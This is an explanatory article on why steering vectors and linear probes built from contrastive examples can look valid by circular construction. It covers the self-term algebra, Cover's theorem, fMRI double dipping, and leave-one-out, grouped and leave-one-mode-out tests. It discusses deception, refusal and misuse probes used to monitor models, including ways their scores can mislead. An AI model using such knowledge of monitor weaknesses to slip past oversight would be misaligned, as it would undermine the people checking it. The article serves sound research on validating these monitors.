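# Circular validation of behavioral directions extracted from contrastive examples

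## What is a behavioral direction, and what can be claimed for it?

A behavioral direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers take to track a behavior, such as refusing a request, lying or flattering the user. They usually obtain it by running the model on one set of examples with the behavior and one without, averaging the internal activity over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. They then use the direction to detect or change the behavior.

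Subtracting the average of one set of examples from the average of another always gives a direction, even if nothing in the model corresponds to the behavior. Each direction therefore needs validation. The validation is circular if a researcher offers as evidence a result that the method used to build or select the direction would have produced anyway.

### Activations and contrastive pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has one vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the activation at that layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

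A contrastive pair is two inputs meant to differ only in whether the behavior is present. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made theirs from multiple-choice questions. One question, for corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to let people modify the model), is whether the model consents to using more slang and less formal language, as people would like it to. Option A is "Yes, I consent to this change" and option B is "No, I don't consent to this change". Both examples in the pair contain the question and both options, but the positive example ends with "(A)" and the negative example with "(B)". The researchers record the activation at that final letter.

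Even this pair differs in two ways, because the answer that consents is also the one labeled A. A feature that differs along with the intended concept is a confound. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) deals with this one by randomizing which letter goes with the behavior, so that the letters average out over many questions. Other confounds are harder to remove. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter, which changes the recipient and the medium as well as the tone. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) keeps the model's reply fixed by placing the same factual statement after either an honest or a dishonest system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the conversation).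 It also leaves out the last five tokens of the reply so that the truth of the statement cannot reveal the label.

### From pairs to a direction

Write hᵢ⁺ for the activation on the positive example of pair i, and hᵢ⁻ for the negative one. With N pairs, the difference-of-means direction is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (average of the h⁺) − (average of the h⁻)

The contrasting examples don't have to be paired with the examples of the behavior. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged a reasoning model's activations around passages where it drops one approach and tries another, then subtracted the average over their whole dataset.

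Two other methods are common. One uses the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the vectors hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ vary most from pair to pair. This may differ from their average direction. The other trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. A logistic-regression probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, and those weights form a direction fitted to separate the two sets rather than to join their averages.

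Different recipes can produce very different directions from the same pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, considered an ideal case where every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The difference of means recovers that vector. The first principal component of the differences is undefined because they do not vary, and a classifier may find roughly the right direction with the wrong length. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, reverse the sign of every second difference when they extract behaviors such as honesty, which turns a constant shift into variation that the principal component can capture. When Im and Li steered a Llama chat model toward corrigible answers, the difference of means gave 90% accuracy, the classifier 82% and the principal component of the differences 68%.

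Im and Li also proved that adding the difference of means to negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared error, than adding any other single vector. The proof holds for any labels, including meaningless ones, so it is a reason to prefer the difference of means but not evidence that a particular direction captures a concept.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. In 2023, Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL with the difference between a single pair of prompts, Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and Zou and colleagues named the wider field representation engineering. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues extracted a direction for refusal. By January 2026, probes were in commercial use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the misuse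 probes Google deployed in its Gemini models.

### Reading, steering and ablation

To detect a behavior, a researcher scores each activation h by its dot product with the direction v, written v · h. This multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The researcher treats a high score as a sign of the behavior. Kramár and colleagues use probes this way to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The method takes little extra compute because the model already computes the activations.

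Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

A positive α should increase the behavior and a negative α should decrease it. Panickssery and colleagues report that Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 on 50 test questions. Adding the corrigibility vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45.

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With r for the direction scaled to length one, the operation is

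h ← h − (h · r) r

After it, the score along r is exactly zero. If the model needs that component to produce the behavior, the behavior should fade.

The usual measure of how well a direction separates positive from negative examples is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, an article on clinical diagnosis, also explains. Suppose three positive examples score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two negative examples score 0.9 and −0.5. The positive example scores higher in five of the six positive–negative pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.0.

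Five examples are too few to conclude anything, because one of the ten ways to assign three positive and two negative labels to these scores gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0. AUROC also ignores margins, so a positive example that scores slightly above a negative one counts as much as one that scores far above it. For that reason, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) prefers d′, which measures the gap between the positive and negative averages relative to the spread around them.

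### Five claims

A paper that presents a "deception direction" may be making any of these claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. The direction separates the examples it came from.
2. It separates new examples of the same kind.
3. It separates other modes of the behavior, meaning other distinct forms of it, as lying by omission differs from lying by fabrication.
4. Changing activations along it changes what the model does.
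5. It is specific to the concept in its name.

The claims are listed in order of strength, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A direction can steer a model without detecting every form of the behavior, and one that detects the behavior well may not steer the model.

A researcher can show that a direction separates the examples it was extracted from just by scoring them. This check can catch bugs, but it provides almost no evidence about the behavior. With few examples and vectors with many dimensions, the subtraction that produces the direction will separate the examples even when the labels are meaningless.

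Separating new examples is a real finding only if those examples played no part in computing the direction or in choosing the layer, sign or threshold. A high AUROC on them shows that the label is decodable, meaning an observer can read it off the activations. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of what different fields mean by "representation", ranks this kind of dependence as the least restrictive sense of the word. In that sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, whether or not anything else in the body uses it.

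To claim that a direction covers other forms of a behavior, the researcher has to leave out one whole form, compute the direction from the rest, and test it on the missing form. Adding more examples of the forms already in the set does not help. A direction's name can suggest a broader behavior than its examples cover. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes, notes that developers present some of them as deception probes although they are effectively trained as lie detectors. A model can deceive without stating anything false, and a lie detector may miss such deception.

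Comparing the directions for different modes is a weaker substitute for this test. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and related behavior, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. These values are weak evidence of partial overlap, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the same average, taken over a shared pool of harmless prompts, and this alone raises the cosines. If two categories' averages and the harmless average are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two categories' directions have a cosine of 0.5 whatever the categories mean. Only scoring one category's examples on another category's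 direction would show whether the reading carries over.

Showing that a direction changes behavior requires an intervention on prompts that were not used to extract it, with comparisons against the unmodified model and against random directions of the same length. The random directions are needed because any large enough push disturbs a model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random direction moved the judged behavior score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength, which makes larger effects hard to attribute to disturbance alone. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence. Reading the activity along a direction tests whether it correlates with the behavior, stimulating or suppressing it tests whether it has an effect, removing it tests whether it is necessary, and removing and then restoring it tests whether it is sufficient.

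A direction that reads a concept well is more likely to steer it well, but does not always do so. Across 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering worked better where the examples separated more widely along the difference of means. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives one reason steering can still fail, which is that the activations may represent a concept nonlinearly, so that the difference of means does not line up with the weights that turn activations into words. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), steering one reasoning model moved an internal readout of the concept the intended way for 48 of 53 mathematical concepts, but such steering had only a small effect on the content of the text.

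Specificity is the hardest of the five to establish, because a direction can change the measured behavior through something else, such as the format of the answers. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions about social norms where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. Under the original lettering, steering shifted the model's preference toward the target answer by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering still shifted the preference toward the old letters by 3.00, but the shift toward the intended meaning was −0.33. Most of the apparent control over norms therefore depended on the letters rather than their meaning. On another dataset of social judgments, however, steering mostly followed the meaning.

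A direction can also capture a concept close to the intended one. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They scored every answer for both frameworks. Prompting for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's. Steering with either vector moved both scores in a similar way, and some pairs of answers were identical word for word. They built each vector by contrasting an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction, and it mostly captured the request to apply a framework, regardless of which one.

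The main experiment used fairly weak steering, which could have hidden a difference between the two vectors, but they still moved the scores together at twice their natural length. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the test can detect specificity. Comparing against the vector for the rival concept exposed the problem. A comparison with random directions would have missed it, because a random direction contains no request to apply a framework.

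### When the evidence and the claim do not match

There is nothing wrong with making only a weaker claim. A company that wants to flag dangerous requests may only need a direction that reliably identifies them in the traffic it receives. Problems arise when researchers use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. Separating the original examples does not prove that a direction detects deception, and successful steering does not prove that the model has an internal variable for honesty.

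The word "represents" makes it easy to confuse a model's activations carrying information about a property with the model using that information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires both, among other things, for a model to represent a property, and a probe score is evidence only that the information is present. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that representation engineering assumes that models represent the concepts in question. That is a reasonable working assumption, but finding a direction with a procedure that relies on it does not show that it is true.

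Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how common the mismatch between claims and methods is. They sorted 185 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models into three levels of increasing strength: correlation, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. For 12.4% the gap was two levels, typically because a probing result was written up as "the model encodes" something.

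The figure is uncertain because a language model did the primary annotation, and when the same model repeated the annotation with one fixed prompt, the share fell to 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were reliable. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can recover the information.

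## Why do the examples used to build a direction separate along it?

A difference-of-means direction averages the differences between paired examples, so each pair shifts the direction slightly toward its own difference. When a researcher scores the same examples along the direction, that shift affects each score. With a hundred pairs and activations with thousands of dimensions, this effect alone can separate the positive examples from the negative ones almost perfectly.

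### The average gap is never negative

Write dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ for the difference between the two activations in pair i. The direction v is the average of the N differences. Along v, the positive example of pair i outscores its partner by dᵢ · v, and the average of these gaps is

(1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ · v) = ((1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ) · v = v · v = |v|²

The average gap is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the positive and negative averages coincide exactly, which practically never happens with real activations. The positive examples therefore score higher on average whatever the labels mean. If the researcher swaps every label, the direction v reverses and the average gap stays the same.

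This guarantee covers only the average gap. Suppose four pairs differ along a single dimension, by 10, −1, −1 and −1. The mean difference is 1.75 and the average gap is 1.75², or about 3.06, but because the outlier sets the direction, the positive example scores higher than the negative one in only one pair. In high dimensions, though, nearly every pair usually separates.

### What happens with meaningless labels

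Suppose a researcher collects 200 unrelated sentences, sorts them into 100 pairs, and flips a coin to decide which sentence in each pair is "positive". The differences now have no direction in common. The gap for one pair splits into two parts:

dᵢ · v = |dᵢ|²/N + (1/N) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The self-term, |dᵢ|²/N, is there because dᵢ is one of the N differences in the average. It is always positive. The cross-terms compare dᵢ with the other differences, and since the labels are random, they are as likely to be negative as positive. (Leave-one-out scoring removes the self-term by computing the direction without pair i.)

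Whether a pair separates depends on how large the self-term is next to the spread of the cross-terms. Let each difference have D independent components with mean zero and variance s². Then:

- |dᵢ|² is about Ds², so the self-term is about Ds²/N.
- Each product dᵢ · dⱼ adds up D small terms with mean zero, and has a standard deviation of s²√D.
- There are N − 1 such products, so the cross-terms together have a standard deviation of s²√(D(N − 1))/N.

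Dividing the self-term by this spread gives

√(D/(N − 1))

The self-term grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, D, while the spread of the cross-terms grows only with √D, so longer vectors make the problem worse. When D is large, the cross-terms roughly follow a normal distribution, so the share of pairs that separate is about Φ(√(D/(N − 1))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

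For activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, this gives practically 100% of pairs separated at N = 100, about 98% at N = 1,000 and about 74% at N = 10,000. At N = 100 the ratio is 6.4, so the chance that a given pair fails to separate is below one in ten billion. These calculations are illustrative and assume that all 4,096 components vary independently and equally.

AUROC is just as vulnerable. If the sentences in each pair are unrelated, comparing a positive example with its partner is no different from comparing it with any other negative example, so the expected AUROC equals the expected share of pairs separated. The two examples in a real contrastive pair usually share a question. Subtracting one from the other cancels the question's content, but AUROC also compares examples from different pairs, where that content doesn't cancel, so AUROC can be lower than the share of pairs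 separated.

The self-term also inflates real effects. Suppose each pair differs by a fixed vector μ of length 2, plus independent noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 components. With 100 pairs, the average gap |v|² is about 45, with 4 from the real difference and 41 from the self-term. All 100 pairs separate, but on new pairs the same direction would rank the positive example higher only about 72% of the time. A direction built from coin-flip labels would also separate all 100 of its own pairs and would rank new pairs correctly 50% of the time, so the in-sample score is the same for a modest real effect as for none.

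### Effective dimension

Real activations do not vary equally in every direction. Let C be the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. Its trace, tr(C), is the sum of its diagonal entries, or the total variance. The average self-term is now tr(C)/N, and each product in the cross-terms has a standard deviation of √tr(C²). The ratio keeps its form if an effective dimension takes the place of D:

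D_eff = tr(C)² / tr(C²)

This quantity is also known as the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies it to text embeddings, traces it to a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one line, and the number of dimensions in the vector when the variation is equal in every direction. A few dominant directions lower it sharply. With one direction of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1, the effective dimension is only about 4.

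The table lists the approximate share of pairs that separate in-sample when the labels are meaningless, calculated from the formula for several effective dimensions.

| Effective dimension | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 62% | 54% | 51% |
| 100 | 97% | 84% | 62% | 54% |
| 600 | over 99.9% | 99% | 78% | 60% |
| 4,096 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 74% |

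Measurements suggest that the bottom row is too pessimistic for real models, but different measurements support different rows. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small 12-layer models with 768-dimensional activations. The participation ratio fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last. Researchers often extract directions from middle layers, where these models would be least prone to spurious separation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that what a single layer of a Llama model adds to the activations is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. That figure is based on the variance explained by the leading principal components, which gives a higher count than the participation ratio, and it describes one layer's contribution rather than the accumulated activation.

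A bigger model does not necessarily have a higher effective dimension. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, did not rise with the length of the activation vector in the subspaces it examined.

None of these studies measured differences between contrastive pairs, which the formula requires. Researchers can compute the effective dimension D_eff from their own differences, but an estimate from N pairs cannot exceed N − 1, so a small dataset will give too low an estimate when D_eff is high. Whitening, a preprocessing step that rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, raises D_eff toward the number of components in the activation vector, and the in-sample separation rises with it.

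### Classifiers and principal components

A trained linear classifier is more prone to this problem than the difference of means, because its training searches for a direction that separates the examples. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labelings of a set of points a flat boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the result by adding one point at a time. Let L(k, D) be the number of labelings of k points in D dimensions that a boundary through the origin can separate. When a new point arrives, each separable labeling of the old points extends to at least one separable labeling of the new set. It extends to two if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are L(k, D − 1) such cases,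 and

L(k + 1, D) = L(k, D) + L(k, D − 1)

Working back to a single point gives

L(k, D) = 2 × [(k−1 choose 0) + (k−1 choose 1) + … + (k−1 choose D−1)]

If k is no larger than D, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient and the total is 2ᵏ, the number of possible labelings. Most classifiers also have a threshold, which lets the boundary miss the origin and counts as one extra dimension. A linear classifier can therefore separate any labeling of up to D + 1 points, as long as the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). The four corners of a square exceed this limit by one point, but a linear classifier can still separate 14 of their 16 labelings. The two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

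With 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee holds for up to 4,097 examples. A classifier trained on 2,000 pairs (4,000 examples) with random labels can therefore separate them perfectly, while the difference of means would separate about 92% of the pairs. Half of all labelings are still separable at 8,194 examples, but the share drops sharply around that point. By Orhan's approximation, a classifier could separate practically all random labelings of 7,500 examples and practically none of 9,000.

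A low effective dimension protects a classifier less than it protects the difference of means. Cover's guarantee applies to points in general position however little they vary in some directions, so a classifier free to use very large weights can exploit those directions. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, makes this harder. Beyond D + 1 points, Cover's exact count is only a rough guide to real activations, because his result has proved hard to extend (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2020, *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*).

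Tight clusters are no better evidence for a direction than a clean split. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes data piling, in which all positive examples land on one point along a direction and all negative examples land on another. Such directions exist once the number of dimensions reaches the number of examples minus one. The spread within each set is then zero, which makes d′ infinite even for random labels.

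Principal components have almost the opposite weakness, because the direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the behavior. A researcher finds the first principal component of all the activations without the labels, and uses them only to decide which end to call positive. With 100 pairs of pure noise, picking the better end would raise the expected share of pairs separated from 50% to about 54%. When Im and Li plotted activations for the corrigibility questions, the positive and negative examples separated along the difference of means and along the classifier's direction, but not along either of the principal-component directions they tried. In one case, the examples differed along a line nearly at right angles to the extracted direction.

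Such a plot shows that principal components can miss a contrast. It is weaker evidence that the difference of means captures the contrast, because with few enough examples, random labels would produce the same plot. If a researcher inspects twenty principal components and keeps the one that best separates the examples, the choice of direction still depends on the labels.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

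Neuroscientists argued over the same error in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in around 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often search for voxels that respond more to one condition than to another, then analyze only those. If they use the same data for both steps, the noise that got a voxel selected also counts toward the result. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009).

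They demonstrated this with an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, that distinguished any two conditions. They split the scanning runs into training and test halves only after this selection. A simple decoder identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, the decoder was about equally accurate.

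When the team selected voxels without looking at the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained statistically significant. The decoder had never trained on the test runs, so using those runs to select voxels was enough to inflate its accuracy. Choosing a model's layer by looking at every example can inflate accuracy in the same way.

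In a second demonstration, the team simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located it by searching for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for the number of voxels searched. They then tested whether the selected voxels responded more to A than to B, although the simulation included no such difference. At the usual 5% significance level, the test found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations. The search had detected a real effect, but it favored voxels where noise happened to raise the response to A.

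Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed all 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%) and could not tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular analysis and they had no way to measure the size of the distortion. They also did not disclose which papers these were. Harold Pashler, who had co-written a harsher critique of brain imaging that year, objected in a blog post, *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, that a secret list conflicts with the idea of science as a public, self-correcting enterprise.

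Scoring a difference-of-means direction on its own examples is a cruder mistake than most of those 57 papers made. It amounts to training and testing a classifier on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no case of that in their field's literature, where researchers widely understood it to be unacceptable. They also point out that even a plain average fits the noise to some degree. The spread of a set of numbers around their own average comes out too small, because each number pulls the average toward itself. Textbooks correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The same pull produces the self-term. The correction is small when each measurement is a single number, but with thousands of dimensions the effect can outweigh everything else.

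Ten years after the 2009 paper, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, still listed circular analysis among the well-known errors that continue to appear in journals. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimated that circular reasoning had affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade. His definition is broader, though, because it includes studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery, whether or not they reuse data.

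### When in-sample separation is nearly harmless

In-sample scores become more trustworthy as the number of pairs grows relative to the effective dimension. By the formula above, a direction built from random labels would separate no more than 55% of its pairs once there are about 63 pairs per effective dimension, which is about 630 pairs for an effective dimension of 10, 6,300 for 100, and 260,000 for 4,096. With 1,000 pairs and an effective dimension of 10, an in-sample score of 95% could not come from the self-term, although a researcher who had tried many layers or token positions would still need to account for that search.

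A researcher can also estimate the self-term's contribution by computing the direction twice, from separate samples of N pairs. The cosine similarity between the two directions is roughly the share of the average in-sample gap that does not come from the self-term. A cosine of 0.99 means the self-term contributes about 1% of the gap, and a cosine of 0.5 means it contributes about half.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested directions for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Directions built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from one sample to the next, but with 200 to 500 examples, the cosine similarity between directions from different samples exceeded 0.99. Samples drawn from the same dataset overlap, which raises the cosine, but not by enough to explain this result. Two samples of 200 from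 a pool of 500 would share about 80 examples, which would give a cosine of only 0.4 if the examples were pure noise.

Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared directions from smaller samples with one computed from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, even pure noise would have produced cosines of about 0.45 and 0.55. The measured values are well above these, but if the cosine at 100 pairs were exactly 0.9, the self-term would still account for about a quarter of the average gap.

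Across many datasets, the size of an in-sample gap can also indicate how strongly a direction will steer a model. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) split each of 38 datasets in half. On one half they computed a direction and its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the direction divided by the total variance within the positive and negative sets. On the other half they measured how strongly steering shifted the model's answers. Across six models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.76. In an artificial setting where they knew the true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the computed direction matched it.

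This is consistent with the algebra. If the labels are meaningless and the partners in each pair are unrelated, the expected ratio is about 1/N, regardless of the number of dimensions. The self-term therefore adds a similar amount to every dataset of the same size, and most of the remaining variation between datasets is real. The correlation is convincing because Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steering on examples that were not used to build the direction. It supports using the ratio to predict which datasets will yield good steering vectors, but a high ratio does not show what a particular vector represents.

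Adding more pairs shrinks the self-term but does not remove a confound such as the answer letter, because the confound also differs between the positive and negative examples in every new pair.

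## What do leave-one-out and held-out tests fix, and how do they leak?

Leave-one-out scoring removes the self-term because each pair is scored with a direction built only from the other pairs. It doesn't correct for near-copies of the pair among the other examples, a layer the researcher chose using all the data, or a confound that runs through the whole dataset. Leaving out larger groups of examples fixes some of these problems, but only if the researcher also makes every choice that depends on the labels without using the left-out examples.

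### Leave-one-out, step by step

As before, dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i. With N pairs, the procedure is:

1. Set pair i aside.
2. Compute the direction from the other pairs: v₋ᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼ.
3. Score both examples of pair i along v₋ᵢ and record the gap, dᵢ · v₋ᵢ.
4. Put the pair back and repeat for every other pair.
5. Report the share of pairs with a positive gap.

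Written out, the gap for pair i is

dᵢ · v₋ᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Leaving out pair i removes the self-term |dᵢ|² but keeps the cross-terms. Suppose we assigned the labels by coin flip. Swapping the labels of pair i would reverse dᵢ without changing v₋ᵢ, so the gap would change sign. Both labelings are equally likely, so the pair would separate half the time, and the expected share of separated pairs would be 50%, no matter how few the pairs or how long the vectors.

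Nobody needs to compute N directions, because the same gap follows from the full direction v:

dᵢ · v₋ᵢ = (N(dᵢ · v) − |dᵢ|²) / (N − 1)

In the earlier example of 100 pairs with a modest real shift, leave-one-out lowers the score from 100% in-sample to about 72%, the share of new pairs the direction would rank correctly.

The 50% is only an average, and a single meaningless dataset can land some way from it. The scores are also not independent, since the product dᵢ · dⱼ counts toward the gaps of both pair i and pair j. With 100 meaningless pairs and many dimensions, this raises the standard deviation of the share from 5 percentage points to about 6.4, so a score of 60% would be unremarkable. (Shuffling the labels and rerunning the procedure measures this spread directly.)

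A leave-one-out score can be low even when the effect is strong, because it measures the direction estimated from N − 1 pairs, which may be much worse than the best one available. In the example with a real shift, the true direction would rank about 98% of new pairs correctly, compared with 72% for the estimated direction.

### Which examples to leave out together

Grouped hold-out extends the procedure from single pairs to sets of related examples. The table runs from the most lenient split to the strictest.

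| Left out together | What this rules out | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples of a pair | The pair's own pull on the direction | Other examples built on the same question |
| All examples of a question | Recognizing a particular question, person or document | Wording that recurs across questions |
| All examples of a template | Dependence on that wording | Topics and formatting typical of the dataset |
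| A whole dataset | Quirks of that dataset | A form of the behavior that other datasets share |
| A behavior mode | Dependence on one form of the behavior | Confounds present in every mode |

These levels do not always nest. If every question appears in every template, leaving out one template still keeps its questions in the training data. To rule out leakage through both, a researcher has to test on templates and questions that were both left out of training.

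Even the most lenient split gives misleading accuracy if it separates the two halves of a pair. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe trained on pairs in which only one version of a question conflicts with its accompanying text. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. The probe had seen a near-copy of each test example with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised accuracy to 0.56.

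Near-copies with the same label have the opposite effect. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a small neural network learned to detect hallucinated answers to questions about scientists. When all questions about a scientist were on the same side of the train-test split, its AUROC was 0.765 on a Llama model and 0.681 on a Mistral model. When questions were split at random, its AUROC rose to 0.904 and 0.867. A different detection method gained only 0.01 to 0.02 from the random split on the same questions, so the inflation depends on how readily a method memorizes individual scientists.

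Sometimes grouping barely matters. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on errors in financial question answering, estimates that sharing documents across folds inflates scores by up to 0.03. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in a model's problem solving, grouping all variants of a problem changed AUROC by at most 0.003. It's hard to know in advance whether grouping will matter, and it takes almost no extra effort.

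Leaving out questions cannot help when the two classes come from different sources. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) took reasoning examples from two mathematics datasets and factual-recall examples from two trivia datasets. On held-out examples, the difference-of-means direction at the best layer had an AUROC of 1.00, but a classifier based only on which words appeared in the text had 0.991. A better test would build the direction from one mathematics dataset and one trivia dataset, then score it on the other two, although the mathematics questions would still share a vocabulary.

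*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how leaving out datasets affects the performance of probes for malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn, gave an AUROC of 0.996. Leaving out one dataset at a time gave 0.912. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by detecting which dataset they came from. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

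The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed dataset of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

Fomin also left out whole categories of prompt, which comes close to leaving out a behavior mode. The pooled AUROC fell by a further 2.8 points. Accuracy on direct harmful requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6%, while accuracy on jailbreaks and on instructions hidden in documents changed by about a point or less. The two datasets of direct harmful requests are very similar, so as long as one stayed in the training data, the probe had in effect been trained on the other too.

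### Leave-one-mode-out

For a claim about a broad behavior such as deception, the natural test leaves out one form of it at a time:

1. Before looking at any activations, list the modes and write down what counts as each. For deception, these might include fabricating a fact, omitting one, and misleading with a true statement.
2. Give each mode its own negative examples, with the same questions and format as its positive ones.
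3. Set one mode aside, along with its negative examples and any near-copies elsewhere in the data.
4. Choose the layer, token position and sign using only the remaining modes, ideally by leaving each of those out in turn.
5. Compute a difference of means within each remaining mode and average these differences, so that a mode with many examples does not dominate.
6. Score the missing mode, repeat for the others, and report every score as well as the average.

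The held-out mode needs separate negatives because a shared pool brings the self-term back. If the harmless prompts used to build the direction also serve as negatives for the held-out mode, each one has already shifted the direction away from itself. With 100 positive examples, 100 shared negatives and an effective dimension of 100, meaningless labels would give an AUROC of about 0.69 on a mode not used to build the direction. Negatives from a single source cause a different problem, because anything that identifies the source will also separate the classes.

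The modes should differ in what the model does, not just in where the examples came from. Fomin's two datasets of harmful requests would make poor modes for this reason. Splitting one behavior into many similar modes makes the test easier, though it looks more thorough. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained a probe on four types of error, such as off-by-one mistakes and wrong units, and tested it on a fifth. All five types scored above 0.91 when held out. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on the surface form of one type, but all five are errors in worked problems, and the scores come from the best layer for each model.

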